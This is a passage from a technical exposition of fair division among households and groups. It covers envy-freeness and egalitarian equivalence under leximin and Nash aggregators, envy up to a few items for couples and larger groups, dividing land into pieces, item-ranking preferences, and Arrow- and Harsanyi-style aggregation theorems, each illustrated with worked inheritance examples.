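| Their own bundle | 1.131 | 1.019 | 0.0024 |
| The reference bundle | 1.049 | 1.049 | 0.0024 |

Eva prefers the couple's own bundle and Hugo prefers the reference bundle, but the household ranks the two bundles equally. Finn and Grace are in the mirror-image position.

Leximin would be a poor choice for this theorem because it seldom ranks two different bundles equally. Two bundles tie only if their lowest scores match, their second-lowest scores match, and so on. A reference bundle with equal amounts of both goods gives Eva and Hugo the same score, so their own bundle would tie with it only if their bundle also gave both of them that score.

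### What the theorems depend on

The theorem about envy can fail if another aggregator replaces leximin. Bade and Segal-Halevi give an example in which a married couple and two single people divide three hectares of meadow and three of woodland. The wife needs more than 0.99 hectares of each to be better off than with the equal share. The husband cares almost entirely about meadow, and the household's aggregator follows his preferences so closely that the couple envy anyone with over 0.01 hectares more meadow.

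One person mildly prefers meadow and the other mildly prefers woodland. In every efficient allocation, either the first person has no woodland or the second has no meadow, because otherwise both would gain by trading.

- If the meadow-lover has no woodland, they need at least 1.78 hectares of meadow to match the equal share. The couple then need at least 1.77 to avoid envying them, but there are only three hectares.
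- If the woodland-lover has no meadow, they need at least 1.78 hectares of woodland, and the wife needs 0.99. That leaves at most 0.23 for the meadow-lover, who then needs at least 1.58 hectares of meadow. The couple need 1.57, which again adds up to more than three.

So no efficient allocation gives everyone the equal share and is envy-free by this aggregator. Bade and Segal-Halevi don't know whether their theorem holds for any aggregator other than leximin, but they conjecture that it holds for aggregators with a strong enough preference for mixtures.

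Strict convexity matters too. Suppose three households divide three hectares of meadow and three of woodland, and each household includes one person who cares only about total area. One of these people lives alone, and the other two are men whose wives value *m* hectares of meadow and *w* of woodland at *m*ᵃ*w*¹⁻ᵃ, where *a* is 0.25 for the first wife and 0.75 for the second. The three people who care only about area each need at least two hectares to do as well as they would with an equal share, so each household gets exactly two. The only efficient way to do this is to give the first couple half a hectare of meadow and one and a half of woodland, the second couple the reverse, and the single person one hectare of each.

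A reference bundle must then have a total area of two hectares, or the single person wouldn't be indifferent. Both husbands are indifferent to any such bundle. But each wife already has her favourite two-hectare bundle, and the reference bundle can't match both. So at least one wife strictly prefers her own bundle to the reference bundle while her husband is indifferent, and every aggregator for that household ranks her bundle higher. Bade and Segal-Halevi show that any two of the three properties (efficiency, the equal-share guarantee and egalitarian equivalence by some aggregator) are still compatible when preferences are convex but not strictly so.

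The results of both methods also depend on how the executor measures utility. When Eva and Hugo trade with Finn and Grace in the leximin market, the couples swap 0.2 hectares. If the executor multiplies Hugo's and Grace's gains and losses relative to the equal share by ten, everyone still ranks the options in the same order, but Eva and Finn become the worst-off members of their households. The couples then swap 0.3 hectares. On the original scale, this lowers Hugo's score from 1.020 to 1.015 and raises Eva's from 1.107 to 1.149.

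This change doesn't affect how the Nash product ranks allocations, because every product for a household rises by the same factor. The ranking can still change if the executor takes the cube root of Hugo's scores, though choices between lotteries could rule that out. The scale doesn't affect whether an allocation is envy-free by at least one aggregator, since that test requires only each part's ranking.

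### Letting one part or a majority decide

An executor who distrusts aggregators might require only that at least one member of each household envies nobody. Bade and Segal-Halevi compare their collective test with a similar one that Ghodsi and colleagues proposed in 2018 for dividing rooms and rent among groups of tenants. The two tests differ when one spouse prefers a neighbour's bundle and the other is indifferent, because the household then has a unanimous preference even though one member envies nobody. They also differ when each spouse envies a different neighbour. After the swap, for example, Eva and Finn both envy somebody but don't agree that any other bundle is better than theirs.

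A division can be efficient and have one envy-free member, as in the market where Finn does the buying. But in the same economy, no efficient division with an envy-free member also meets the equal-share guarantee.

Suppose Finn, Hugo and Grace envy nobody. Hugo and Grace each represent only themselves, while Finn and Eva share a bundle. Finn cares more about meadow than Grace does, so the couple's bundle must either match Grace's or have more meadow and less woodland. Eva cares less about meadow than Grace does. Since Grace doesn't envy the couple, Eva must like Grace's bundle at least as much as the one she shares with Finn.

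Efficiency also requires Hugo to have less meadow and more woodland than Grace. Hugo doesn't envy Grace, and Eva cares even more about woodland than he does, so she strictly prefers Hugo's bundle to Grace's. Eva therefore likes Grace's bundle at least as much as the couple's, and strictly prefers Hugo's to the couple's. The equal share is the average of the three bundles, so by strict convexity she prefers it to the couple's bundle. If Eva is instead the one who envies nobody, Finn prefers the equal share to the couple's bundle for the same reason.

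Another possibility is majority rule, which Bade and Segal-Halevi suggest for democratic countries that might approve a settlement by referendum. They describe two versions, which can give different answers. One requires at least half the members of each household to be free of envy. The other requires only that no majority of a household envies the same neighbour.

Suppose Eva and Finn have a daughter, Lena, with an *a* of 0.5. If the family holds one hectare of each good, Lena scores Hugo's and Grace's bundles at 0.98 and envies neither. The allocation fails the first version because two of the three family members envy somebody. It passes the second because only Eva envies Hugo and only Finn envies Grace. Half of a couple is one person, so in that case the first version conflicts with the equal-share guarantee just as the one-member test does.

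Majority rankings may also be circular. Suppose three sisters share a bundle of meadow, orchard and woodland, and each has a different favourite. A sister's score is the amount of her favourite raised to the power 0.6, multiplied by the amounts of the other two goods, each raised to the power 0.2.

| Bundle | Meadow | Orchard | Woodland |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| East | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
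| South | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The three bundles contain the same amounts in a different order, so each sister prefers the one with the most of her favourite. Two sisters prefer North to East, two prefer East to South, and two prefer South to North.

This undermines the market proof, which relies on each household having a best affordable bundle. If the three goods cost the same, the sisters have none. Two of them can agree on an improvement unless they want to move in exactly opposite directions, which can't be true of all three pairs at once. Even when a bundle is one sister's favourite, the other two would both give up some of her favourite good for more of theirs.

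The difficulty goes beyond this method of proof. In the 2023 article, Bade and Segal-Halevi report that even when recipients have complete but intransitive rankings, some economies have no efficient envy-free allocation, and some have no efficient egalitarian-equivalent allocation. The 2020 paper leaves fairness by majority for divisible goods as an open question, although Segal-Halevi and other co-authors have studied fairness by majority for land and for indivisible goods.

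### Both weaker tests at once

The leximin theorem produces an allocation without envy, and the Nash theorem produces one with egalitarian equivalence. Sometimes no single allocation has both properties, even when nobody has more than one part.

Suppose four single people with different values of *a* divide meadow and woodland. In an egalitarian-equivalent allocation, each is indifferent between their own bundle and the reference bundle. Because their tastes differ, efficiency lets at most one of them hold the reference bundle. Of the other three, at least two must both have more meadow and less woodland than the reference bundle, or both have the reverse. Suppose two have more meadow. The one with the weaker taste for meadow is indifferent between their own bundle and the reference bundle, so the one with the stronger taste strictly prefers the other's bundle to the reference bundle, and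 therefore to their own. The same reasoning applies if both have more woodland, so someone is always envious.

With three people, an allocation can be efficient, egalitarian-equivalent and envy-free, because one person can hold the reference bundle and the other two can differ from it in opposite directions. For example, a single person with an *a* of 0.5 could replace Eva and Finn. If that person takes about 1.013 hectares of each good, and Hugo and Grace keep their bundles from the egalitarian-equivalent allocation, the result meets all three conditions.

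Bade and Segal-Halevi cite Thomson (1990), *On the non existence of envy-free and egalitarian-equivalent allocations in economies*, for the general conflict. They say it shows that, with three or more people, efficient egalitarian-equivalent allocations are almost never envy-free. But Cato (2020), in *Compatibility of egalitarian equivalence and envy-freeness in a continuum-agent economy*, points out that Thomson's paper is about goods that can't be split.

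For divisible goods, Thomson's 2007 survey cites an example by the economist Andrew Postlewaite, which Daniel described in 1978. In it, every efficient egalitarian-equivalent allocation gives one person at least as much of every good as someone else, and more of at least one. Cato studies an economy with infinitely many people whose tastes vary continuously. If these people score bundles as the people in the inheritance examples do, the two tests are compatible with efficiency only if everyone has the same tastes.

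### The case for each test

The main objection to an aggregator is that it overrides a part that was supposed to have a veto. The couple's preference was incomplete because nobody could say how much loss to Finn a gain to Eva would justify. Using leximin imposes an answer, and Eva could reasonably say she never agreed to it. If the couple had both accepted one ranking, the executor could have treated them as one person from the start.

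This objection is weaker when a recipient chose the rule before seeing the bundles. A company might have a written policy of judging each office by the criterion it meets least well. Leximin then applies the company's own policy, as long as the criteria have comparable scales. Bade and Segal-Halevi similarly describe their aggregators as ideas of justice that a family might hold. The objection is also weaker when an analyst inferred the parts from one person's choices, because no second person is being overruled.

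Requiring no envy under at least one aggregator, rather than under all of them, avoids choosing between Eva and Finn. Eva's complaint alone makes the allocation unfair under the unanimous test, but under the weaker test Finn can block it by preferring the bundle they have. This is easier to defend when the couple must share whatever they get, because giving them Hugo's bundle would help Eva at Finn's expense. It would be much harder to defend without the equal-share guarantee, because Finn could then block Eva's complaint about a bundle that she scores at 0.61.

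Relying on one envy-free member makes most sense when that member already has authority to decide for the others, as a guardian might. Otherwise the executor has to explain why Finn's contentment should count for more than Eva's envy. Majority rule is more natural for a country, where giving every citizen a veto would block almost any settlement, but it can leave the same minority dissatisfied every time. Its result also depends on how the analyst lists the parts. A company that lists safety twice gives it two votes, whereas the duplicate doesn't affect whether the division is envy-free under at least one aggregator.

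When preferences are strictly convex, the most defensible compromise is to give every part at least its equal share and ensure that no household unanimously prefers another's bundle. An efficient allocation with both properties always exists, and checking for them does not require comparing Eva's gains with Finn's. The executor can use the leximin market to find such an allocation without claiming that leximin is the right way to settle the couple's disagreements.

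## Indivisible goods, land and partly known rankings

The equal-share guarantee has worked in every example so far because meadow and woodland can be split. Suppose instead that Ada and Ben inherit only a piano. Whoever doesn't get it has nothing, which is worth less than half a piano, and envies the other. The existence proof for the guarantee fails at its first step, which was to take the best allocation among those that give every part at least the equal share. The even split ensured that there was at least one such allocation, but there are none for the piano because it can't be split.

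Ada and Ben could divide the piano by selling it and splitting the money, or by taking turns with it. They could also toss a coin, which gives them equal chances but leaves the loser envious. If they have to keep every item whole and can't use money, some envy may be unavoidable, and the question becomes how much envy they have to accept.

### Envy up to a few items

An allocation is envy-free up to *c* goods if nobody would envy another household after mentally removing at most *c* items from that household's bundle. In symbols, for every person *i* in household *g* and every other household *h*, there must be a set *B* of at most *c* items in *h*'s bundle such that

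*uᵢ*(*A_g*) ≥ *uᵢ*(*A_h* without *B*),

where *A_g* and *A_h* are the two households' bundles. Different people may remove different items. Most of the results below also assume that people value a bundle by adding up the values of its items.

Giving the piano to Ada is envy-free up to one good, because Ben has nothing to envy once he ignores the piano. An allocation that is envy-free up to one good exists for any number of people and items, as long as each recipient is a single person.

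This is no longer true when the members of a household disagree. Suppose two families of three inherit a piano, a car and a boat. In each family, one person wants only the piano and the car, one wants only the car and the boat, and one wants only the piano and the boat. Anyone whose family gets neither of the items they want will envy the other family, which has both, even if one of them is removed. A family needs at least two items to give each member something they want, so the two families would need four items in total.

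Larger families can make the envy worse. Suppose there are five items and each family has ten people, one for every set of three items. Each family then needs at least three items, but at most one family can get that many, so removing two items isn't always enough to eliminate envy. With seven items and 35 people per family, removing three isn't always enough. In this pattern, the unavoidable envy grows like the logarithm of the family's size.

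Kyropoulou, Suksompong and Voudouris (2019), in *Almost Envy-Freeness in Group Resource Allocation*, found which group sizes are small enough to avoid the problem when two groups divide items and each person either wants an item or doesn't. Items can always be divided between a group of five and a single person, or between a group of three and a group of two, so that removing one item ends any envy. They also considered a stricter test, in which envy must disappear after removing any item, even one the envious person doesn't want. A division that passes this test is guaranteed only when each group has one person.

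An older argument gives an upper limit for two groups of any size. If the items could be cut, it would be possible to split them into two bundles that all *n* people in the two groups consider equal, cutting at most *n* items. Giving each cut item whole to one group or the other then leaves an allocation that is envy-free up to *n* goods. For two groups with a million people in total, the unavoidable envy could therefore have been anywhere from about ten items to a million.

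Manurangsi and Suksompong (2021) closed this gap in *Almost Envy-Freeness for Groups*. They proved that the right number is of order √*n*, which for a million people is about a thousand, up to a constant factor. The same order holds for any fixed number of groups.

Their proof uses discrepancy theory, which studies how evenly one can colour a collection of overlapping sets. Suppose each person lists the items they want, and the executor colours every item red or blue. If each list has almost as many red items as blue ones, the executor can give the red items to one group and the blue to the other, and everyone will have little reason to envy the other group. Tossing a coin for each item would leave imbalances that grow with the number of items. Joel Spencer showed in 1985 that, for *n* lists, a careful colouring keeps every imbalance to the order of √*n*, however many items there are, and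 that this order is the best possible for some collections of lists.

An efficient algorithm can find an allocation that meets the √*n* bound. But Manurangsi and Suksompong also proved that doing substantially better is NP-hard, even when the executor knows that a completely envy-free allocation exists.

*Discrepancy Beyond Additive Functions with Applications to Fair Division* (2025) extends the colouring method to people who don't simply add up the values of items. For a fixed number of colours, the bound rises only slightly, to the order of √(*n* log *n*).

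### Couples

These bounds are not very informative about small households, which matter most for inheritances. Gölz and Yaghoubizade use the example of siblings dividing the weeks of the year at a family cottage. They found that one removal is always enough for two couples but not for three, and they prove the result for two couples by first making sure that one person is satisfied.

Suppose one couple, Eva and Hugo, is dividing items with another, Finn and Grace. The executor lists the items from Eva's favourite to her least favourite, pairs them in order (first with second, third with fourth, and so on), and gives each couple one item from every pair. Eva then has no envy beyond one item, because if she ignores the other couple's item from the top pair, each of their remaining items is worth no more to her than her own couple's item from the pair above. The executor still has to choose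 which couple gets which item in each pair. A linear program finds a choice that satisfies the other three people but may split the items in up to two pairs. Gölz and Yaghoubizade show that those items can be given out whole in a way that works for all four people, though the couples may first have to swap all their other items.

An example with five items shows why this can't work for three couples. Everyone values a painting at 2, two favourite items at 3 each, and the other two at 0.

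| Couple | One spouse's favourites | The other spouse's favourites |
|---|---|---|
| Eva and Hugo | Piano and car | Boat and clock |
| Jane and Karl | Piano and boat | Car and clock |
| Grace and Finn | Piano and clock | Car and boat |

Each person values three items. If their household got none of the three, one of the other two households would have at least two of them, and the person would still envy that household after one was removed. So each person's household must get at least one item that person values. Only the painting can satisfy both spouses on its own. Since there are only five items, one couple must get the painting alone and the other two must get two items each.

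The piano, car, boat and clock can form two pairs in only three ways, and each way matches the favourites of one couple. If that couple has the painting, each spouse sees another household with both of their favourites, and even one favourite is worth more to them than the painting. If the couple has one of the pairs instead, one spouse gets nothing they value. Every allocation therefore leaves someone envious even after one item is removed from the household they envy. Removing two items is enough here, because the items can be divided so that no couple has more than two.

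*Bad News for Couples* (Dupré la Tour, 2026) proves that the unavoidable envy can keep growing as couples are added, reaching the order of √*n* even when no group has more than two members. Pasin Manurangsi and Raghu Meka had previously suggested that small groups might do better.

The proof uses couples with opposite tastes, where one spouse wants exactly the items in some set *S* and the other wants exactly the rest. If both are free of envy up to *c* items, adding their two conditions shows that no other household has over 2*c* more items than theirs. Since all the bundles are then about the same size, a household with too many items from *S* would make one spouse envious, and a household with too few would have too many of the other items and make the other spouse envious. So every bundle must contain nearly the same number of items from *S*, even if the household receiving it has no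 interest in *S*. In much the same way, Eva and Finn's opposite tastes forced Hugo and Grace to hold identical bundles of land. With enough couples, each with its own set *S*, the executor again has to colour lists evenly.

For *k* households with *n* people in total, Dupré la Tour's lower bound is

*c* ≥ (1/96) √((*n* − *k*)/2 − 1).

The bound describes growth but is far too low to be useful for small numbers. It rules out *c* = 1 only when there are more than about 18,000 couples, although three are enough to do so. It does show that what matters is *n* − *k*, the number of people beyond one per household. If one household has a few members and everyone else is single, a fixed number of removals is enough no matter how many single people join, at least when the number of households is a power of a prime. For other numbers of households, Dupré la Tour's upper bound has an extra factor that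 can grow with the number of items.

Couples do much better if the executor checks each household's share against the whole estate instead of against every other household's share. An allocation is proportional up to *c* goods if every person would value their household's bundle at at least 1/*k* of the total after adding at most *c* items from outside it. Gölz and Yaghoubizade give a fast algorithm that achieves this with one added item for one member of each household, two for the next member, and so on. Two added items are therefore enough for each member of a couple, however many couples there are. The allocation is also efficient, even compared with allocations that split items.

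*Nearly Tight Bounds for Proportional Group Fair Divisions and One-Sided Discrepancy* (Shekhovtsov, Sokolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that for larger groups the number of added items needed grows like the square root of the average group size, apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier upper bounds depended on the size of the largest group, so the improvement is greatest when one large group divides items with many small groups. The new proof uses the fact that proportionality sets only a minimum on what a group gets, whereas the colouring method also sets a maximum.

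However, proportionality up to one good can be a weak guarantee when there are few items. In the five-item example, each person values the whole estate at 8, so a third of it is worth about 2.67. A favourite item is worth 3, and anyone who doesn't already have one can add one, so every allocation meets this standard, even one that gives a couple nothing.

Typical cases may also be much easier than the worst case. Gölz and Yaghoubizade took real allocation problems from the fair-division website Spliddit and paired up the participants as if they were couples. Every problem had an allocation that was envy-free up to one good. Actual couples might disagree more or less than these artificial ones.

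### Satisfying half of each group

When the groups are cities or countries, an executor might settle for satisfying some fraction of each group's members. In *Democratic Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods*, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong (2017) call an allocation *h*-democratic fair if at least a fraction *h* of the members of every group consider it fair. For two groups of any size, they give an efficient method for finding an allocation that is envy-free up to one good for at least half the members of each group.

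No method can guarantee more than half, even if it allows any fixed number of removals. Suppose each group has one member for every possible list of wanted items. However the executor divides the items, one group gets no more items than the other. At least about half of that group's members find at least as many of their wanted items in the other bundle as in their own. When there are many items, the gap exceeds the fixed number of removals for nearly all of these members.

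The executor can satisfy more people by using a weaker fairness standard. Suppose a member is content if their group's bundle is worth at least as much to them as their third-favourite item. For two groups, a procedure by Segal-Halevi and Suksompong guarantees this for at least 7/9 of each group, and no procedure can guarantee it for more than 7/8. The groups take turns picking an item by vote, and members who lose early votes get more weight in later ones.

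The guarantees are weaker for three or more groups. With *k* groups, the executor can find an allocation that is envy-free up to two goods for 1/*k* of the members of each group, but the procedure may take exponential time. With ten groups, such an allocation could leave 90 per cent of each group dissatisfied.

### Dividing land into pieces

Land can be split, so the equal-share guarantee is available again, but a fair division may leave each household with many scattered plots. Segal-Halevi and Nitzan measure this scattering by the number of separate pieces needed to divide a line, such as a river bank or the opening hours of a conference room.

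Suppose two families of three divide a river bank. Each person values only one stretch, all six stretches are different, and the two families' stretches alternate along the bank. Any piece that reached from one person's stretch to a relative's would include the whole stretch of someone in the other family. For everyone to get something they value, each family therefore needs three separate pieces, making six in total.

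Cutting the bank once in the middle would satisfy two of the three people in each family, but the third would get nothing. The cut also passes a test of average fairness, which adds up the members' values and treats each family as one person. Like other ways of adding up utilities, this test makes sense only if the members' values are on a common scale.

The next table gives the number of pieces that may be needed to meet the equal-share guarantee for *n* people in total. A range means that the exact number is unknown.

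| Households | On average | For everyone | For half of each household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | *n* | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | *n* to 2*n* − 1 | *n*/4 to *n*/2 |
| 4 | 4 | *n* to 2*n* − 3 | *n*/3 to *n*/2 |

For two households, one cut is always enough to give at least half the members of each household a part they value at half the bank or more. To find the cut, each person marks the point that splits the bank into two parts they value equally, and the executor finds the middle mark in each household. The executor then cuts between these two marks and gives each household the side containing its own middle mark.

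Unanimous fairness is practical for a few heirs, but for two countries with a million citizens each, it might require two million pieces. Segal-Halevi and Nitzan compare this with the border between India and Bangladesh, where until 2015 Bangladesh contained 102 Indian enclaves and India contained 71 Bangladeshi ones. Satisfying only half of each country's citizens doesn't solve the problem for three or more countries, because the number of pieces can still grow with the population.

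The problem disappears if people don't already belong to a household. *Cutting a Cake Fairly for Groups Revisited* (2023) describes a company that rents a holiday cottage for two weeks and sends its 20 employees in two groups of ten. If everyone prefers a longer stay to a shorter one, each employee can mark the moment that splits the fortnight into two equally good parts. The company then divides the fortnight between the tenth and eleventh marks, and the ten employees with the earliest marks go first. Nobody envies the other group, and each group gets one unbroken period. Kyropoulou and colleagues prove a similar result for indivisible items. If the executor can assign people to two groups, an allocation that is envy-free up to one good always exists, whatever the required group sizes.

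### Knowing only how people rank single items

With indivisible items, a recipient's preference may also look incomplete because nobody has asked enough questions. Twenty items can form more than a million bundles, so an executor will usually ask people to rank individual items rather than bundles.

*Fair Division under Ordinal Preferences* (Bouveret, Endriss and Lang, 2010) studies what an executor can conclude from such rankings. The paper assumes that more items are better, and that replacing an item with a higher-ranked one always improves a bundle. Bundle A is then certainly better than a different bundle B if each item in B can be matched with its own item in A that ranks at least as high.

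Suppose Ada ranks a piano first, then a car, a boat and a clock. She certainly prefers the piano and the boat to the car and the clock, because the piano beats the car and the boat beats the clock. But her ranking doesn't show whether she prefers the piano and the clock to the car and the boat. If she values the four items at 10, 3, 2 and 1, the piano and the clock are worth 11 and the other two are worth 5. If she values them at 5, 4, 3 and 1, the totals are 6 and 7.

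A completion is a complete ranking of the bundles that fits what the executor knows. An allocation is possibly envy-free if each recipient has at least one completion under which they envy nobody. It is necessarily envy-free if nobody envies anybody under any completion. Suppose Ben ranks the car first, then the clock, the piano and the boat.

| Ada gets | Ben gets | Does Ada envy Ben? | Does Ben envy Ada? | Envy-free? |
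|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano, boat | Car, clock | No | No | Necessarily |
| Piano, clock | Car, boat | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly |
| Piano | Car, boat, clock | Unknown | No | Possibly |
| Piano, car | Boat, clock | No | Yes | No |

Finding a possibly envy-free allocation of all the items is easy. A recipient who doesn't get their favourite item needs at least two others, because with only one they would certainly envy whoever got the favourite. So with *n* recipients and *t* different favourites, such an allocation exists only if there are at least 2*n* − *t* items. Three siblings who all ranked the piano first, for example, would need five items. Bouveret and colleagues show that this number is also enough. In their procedure, the recipients go in turn, and anyone whose favourite is still there takes it and leaves. The others then pick one item each in order, and another in reverse order.

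Necessary envy-freeness is much stricter. Every recipient must get their favourite item, since someone who doesn't might value it more than all the others combined. Everyone must also get the same number of items, because the executor can't rule out that a recipient always prefers more items to fewer. With two recipients, an allocation of all the items is necessarily envy-free exactly when each recipient gets their favourite, at least two of their top three, at least three of their top five, and so on. Giving Ada the piano and boat and Ben the car and clock meets this condition.

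For two recipients, an efficient algorithm can decide whether such an allocation exists. Early versions took time proportional to the cube of the number of items, and *A Generalization of the AL method for Fair Allocation of Indivisible Objects* (2014) reduced this to the square. Bouveret and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete when the number of recipients can vary, even with only two items per recipient. *Computational complexity of necessary envy-freeness* (Aziz, Schlotter and Walsh, 2024) showed that it is already NP-complete for three recipients.

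A necessarily envy-free allocation often doesn't exist, so an executor may need a less demanding goal. In *Fair Assignment of Indivisible Objects under Ordinal Preferences*, Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2013) propose some fairness criteria, based on item rankings, that can always be met.

### Missing answers and real disagreements

Necessary envy-freeness is the unanimous test applied to completions instead of parts. If each possible complete ranking of Ada's bundles counts as a part, the executor can be certain about exactly those comparisons on which all the parts agree. Possible envy-freeness likewise corresponds to being envy-free by at least one aggregator. The proofs are similar too. Bouveret and colleagues also have to build a single ranking that puts a recipient's own bundle above all the others, because a different completion for each comparison wouldn't be enough.

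But Ada has only one true ranking, and the other completions are mistakes the executor might make about her. Rejecting every trade that is worse for her under some completion could block trades she wants. Suppose Ada has the piano and the clock, and Ben has the car and the boat. They may both prefer to swap bundles, but neither prefers the swap under every completion. Asking each of them which bundle they prefer would show whether they both want to swap. With four items and two each, an item ranking leaves open only this comparison between complementary pairs.

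When asking isn't practical, the executor can estimate the missing answers. Maruo, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Informed Learning for Fair Division*, surveyed 2,000 people in Japan about 33 household chores, hid some of the answers, and trained a neural network to fill them in so that the division would be fair. In tests with two people and 70 or 90 per cent of each person's answers hidden, the average envy under their best method was between 32 and 70 per cent of that under the best simple method. Their method assumes that each person has one complete set of values to estimate.

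Clara and David each have their own values, so they can disagree about bundles even if they rank the individual items identically. Suppose both rank the piano first, then the car, the boat and the clock. Clara values these items at 10, 3, 2 and 1, and David values them at 5, 4, 3 and 1. Clara prefers the piano and the clock to the car and the boat, by 11 to 5, while David prefers the car and the boat, by 7 to 6. An executor who saw only their item rankings might wrongly conclude that the couple agree and that a few more questions would complete their ranking. Asking them separately would reveal the disagreement but not resolve it. The executor would then have to give them a bundle that both find fair, or choose one of the weaker tests.

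## Ranking the allocations that pass the tests

Many allocations may pass the tests, in which case the executor needs another way to choose among them. When Eva and Hugo trade with Finn and Grace at a price of 1, for example, every swap from 0.2 to about 0.39 hectares is efficient, leaves nobody envious and gives everyone at least the equal share. Eva and Finn want the largest of these swaps, and Hugo and Grace want the smallest.

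Choices like this are common when preferences are incomplete, and Mandler points out that efficiency then gives little guidance on policy. Economists usually argue that pollution makes a market outcome inefficient, so some remedy could benefit everyone. But when people's preferences have enough gaps, an efficient outcome remains efficient after slight pollution, because every remedy goes against at least one of somebody's conflicting preferences.

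To choose, the executor needs to rank whole allocations using the rankings of the people involved. The executor can either rank one allocation above another only when people agree, leaving the other pairs unranked, or add up utilities.

### Rankings with gaps

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked which rules could turn individual rankings into a ranking for the group, given three conditions:

- The rule works for any complete rankings that people might have.
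- If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- The rule ranks two options by looking only at how each person ranks those two. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that, with three or more options, the only such rules that always give a complete and transitive ranking are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always become the group's. Leximin and sums of scores avoid this result because they use the size of people's scores as well as their rankings.

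Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, kept Arrow's conditions but allowed gaps in the group's ranking. There need not be a dictator, but there must be a group of one or more people with vetoes. The executor has to rank *x* above *y* if everyone in this group prefers *x*, and has to leave the two unranked if any two members disagree.

The proof starts with the smallest group whose shared strict preferences always decide the ranking. Such a group exists because the preferences shared by everyone always decide it. Suppose Eva belongs to the group and prefers *x* to *y*, some other members don't, and the executor ranks *y* at least as high as *x*. Opinions about a third option *w* can't affect how *x* and *y* are ranked, so we can assume that everyone in the group prefers *x* to *w*. We can also assume that the members who share Eva's preference, and everyone outside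 the group, prefer *w* to *y*, while the remaining members prefer *y* to *w*.

The executor must rank *x* above *w* because the whole group does. If the executor also ranked *y* at least as high as *x* when Eva objects, *y* would have to rank above *w*. But only the group's remaining members prefer *y* to *w*, and Weymark shows that people who prevail once against everyone else always prevail. The remaining members would then be a smaller group with the same power, which contradicts the choice of the smallest group. So the executor can't rank *y* that high when Eva objects.

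If the rule treats everyone alike, the group with vetoes must include everybody. Weymark proves that, with a slightly stronger unanimity condition, the only such rule ranks *x* at least as high as *y* exactly when every person does. The efficiency test already uses this comparison, so the rule leaves all the swaps from 0.2 to 0.39 hectares unranked. If only Eva and Finn had vetoes, the executor could rank these swaps, because they agree, but Hugo and Grace would have no say. Weymark describes this as a trade-off between sharing power widely and having a ranking with few gaps.

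Treating disagreements as ties doesn't help either. Allan Gibbard proved a similar result in 1969 for complete rankings whose ties need not be transitive. Weymark notes that if no individual is indifferent between any two options, the same options are unbeaten whether the executor treats disagreements as ties or as gaps.

*Aggregating partially ordered preferences*, by Pini, Rossi and colleagues, allows gaps in the individual rankings too. Each household can then count as one agent, whose ranking is the unanimous preference of its members. Arrow's theorem doesn't directly apply here, as *Graph Aggregation* (2016) also notes. For example, if an executor ranks one option above another exactly when every agent does, the rule satisfies unanimity and independence without a dictator.

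But every agent is then what Pini and colleagues call a weak dictator. If a weak dictator prefers *x* to *y*, the executor may leave the two unranked but can never rank *y* equal to or above *x*. Pini and colleagues prove that there must be at least one weak dictator when there are three or more options and the executor's ranking always has a clear top or a clear bottom, which several tied options may share.

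An executor who has to choose one allocation would want a ranking with a clear best option. Suppose the weak dictator is a household that prefers *x* to everything else. No option can then rank above *x* or tie with it, so if there is a clear best option, it must be *x*, whatever the other households want. Requiring a clear best option for every possible set of preferences therefore brings back something close to Arrow's dictator.

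The executor could instead let a majority of agents decide, so that one option beats another only if the agents who prefer it outnumber those who prefer the other or can't compare the two. Pini and colleagues show that this works without a weak dictator if the agents' rankings are similar enough, or if each agent ranks so few pairs that no chains of preferences can form.

These theorems assume that people might have any ranking of the options. In the inheritance examples, each person cares only about their own household's land, which rules out many rankings, so the theorems don't strictly apply to dividing the land. They do apply to a family choosing among several uses for land they will share.

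### Adding up utilities

Choices between lotteries reveal more than rankings do, and John Harsanyi used this in 1955 to argue for adding up utilities. Suppose everyone, including the executor, judges lotteries by expected utility, and the executor accepts any change that everyone else accepts. Harsanyi showed that the executor must then rank options by a weighted sum,

θ₁*u*₁(*x*) + θ₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + θₙ*u*ₙ(*x*),

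where *uᵢ* is person *i*'s utility and θ*ᵢ* is the weight on it. Roughly, unanimity makes the executor's utility depend only on the individuals' utilities, and expected utility makes that dependence linear.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. In *Partial Utilitarianism*, Danan (2022) describes a later version by Philippe Mongin. It requires one rule that covers every possible set of utilities and ranks any two options using only people's utilities for those two. The weights then have to stay the same whatever utilities people have, but the executor still has to choose them.

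With incomplete preferences, each household has a set of utility functions instead of one. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends Harsanyi's result to this case. The executor's ranking may also be incomplete, and a set of weighted sums of utilities replaces the single weighted sum.

Danan shows that if the executor's ranking must be complete and the rule must cover every possible set of incomplete preferences, the only ranking that meets three further conditions treats every option as equally good. The ranking must satisfy the independence condition for lotteries, treat two options as equal whenever everyone is indifferent between them, and depend only on people's utilities for the two options being compared.

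To see why, suppose *x* is worth 0.1 more than *y* to Hugo and 0.3 more to Eva. Danan proves that only the range of each household's gains matters under these conditions. Any ranking that holds for a wide range must also hold for a narrower range inside it.

A more divided household might have gains from choosing *x* over *y* that run from −0.3 to 0.3. Swapping *x* and *y* leaves this range unchanged. If every household were divided in this way, a complete ranking would have to rank *x* and *y* equally. Eva and Hugo's range of 0.1 to 0.3 lies inside the wider one, so the ranking must put *x* and *y* equal for them too, even though both prefer *x*. The same argument works for every pair of options.

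Danan describes two ways out, which give up different conditions. The executor can accept gaps and rank *x* above *y* only when every weighting in some set agrees, whichever member's utility represents each household. Or the executor can have a complete ranking by scoring each option at its worst case,

min over θ in Θ of Σ θ*ᵢ* min *uᵢ*(*x*),

where Θ is the set of weightings and the second minimum is over household *i*'s utility functions. This gives up independence for lotteries.

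The next table compares the two for Eva, Hugo, Finn and Grace, treating their scores as expected utilities. In the last row, Eva and Hugo get 0.78 hectares of meadow and 1.16 of woodland, and Finn and Grace get the rest.

| Allocation | Eva | Hugo | Finn | Grace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap of 0.2 hectares | 1.107 | 1.020 | 1.107 | 1.020 |
| Swap of 0.3 hectares | 1.149 | 1.015 | 1.149 | 1.015 |
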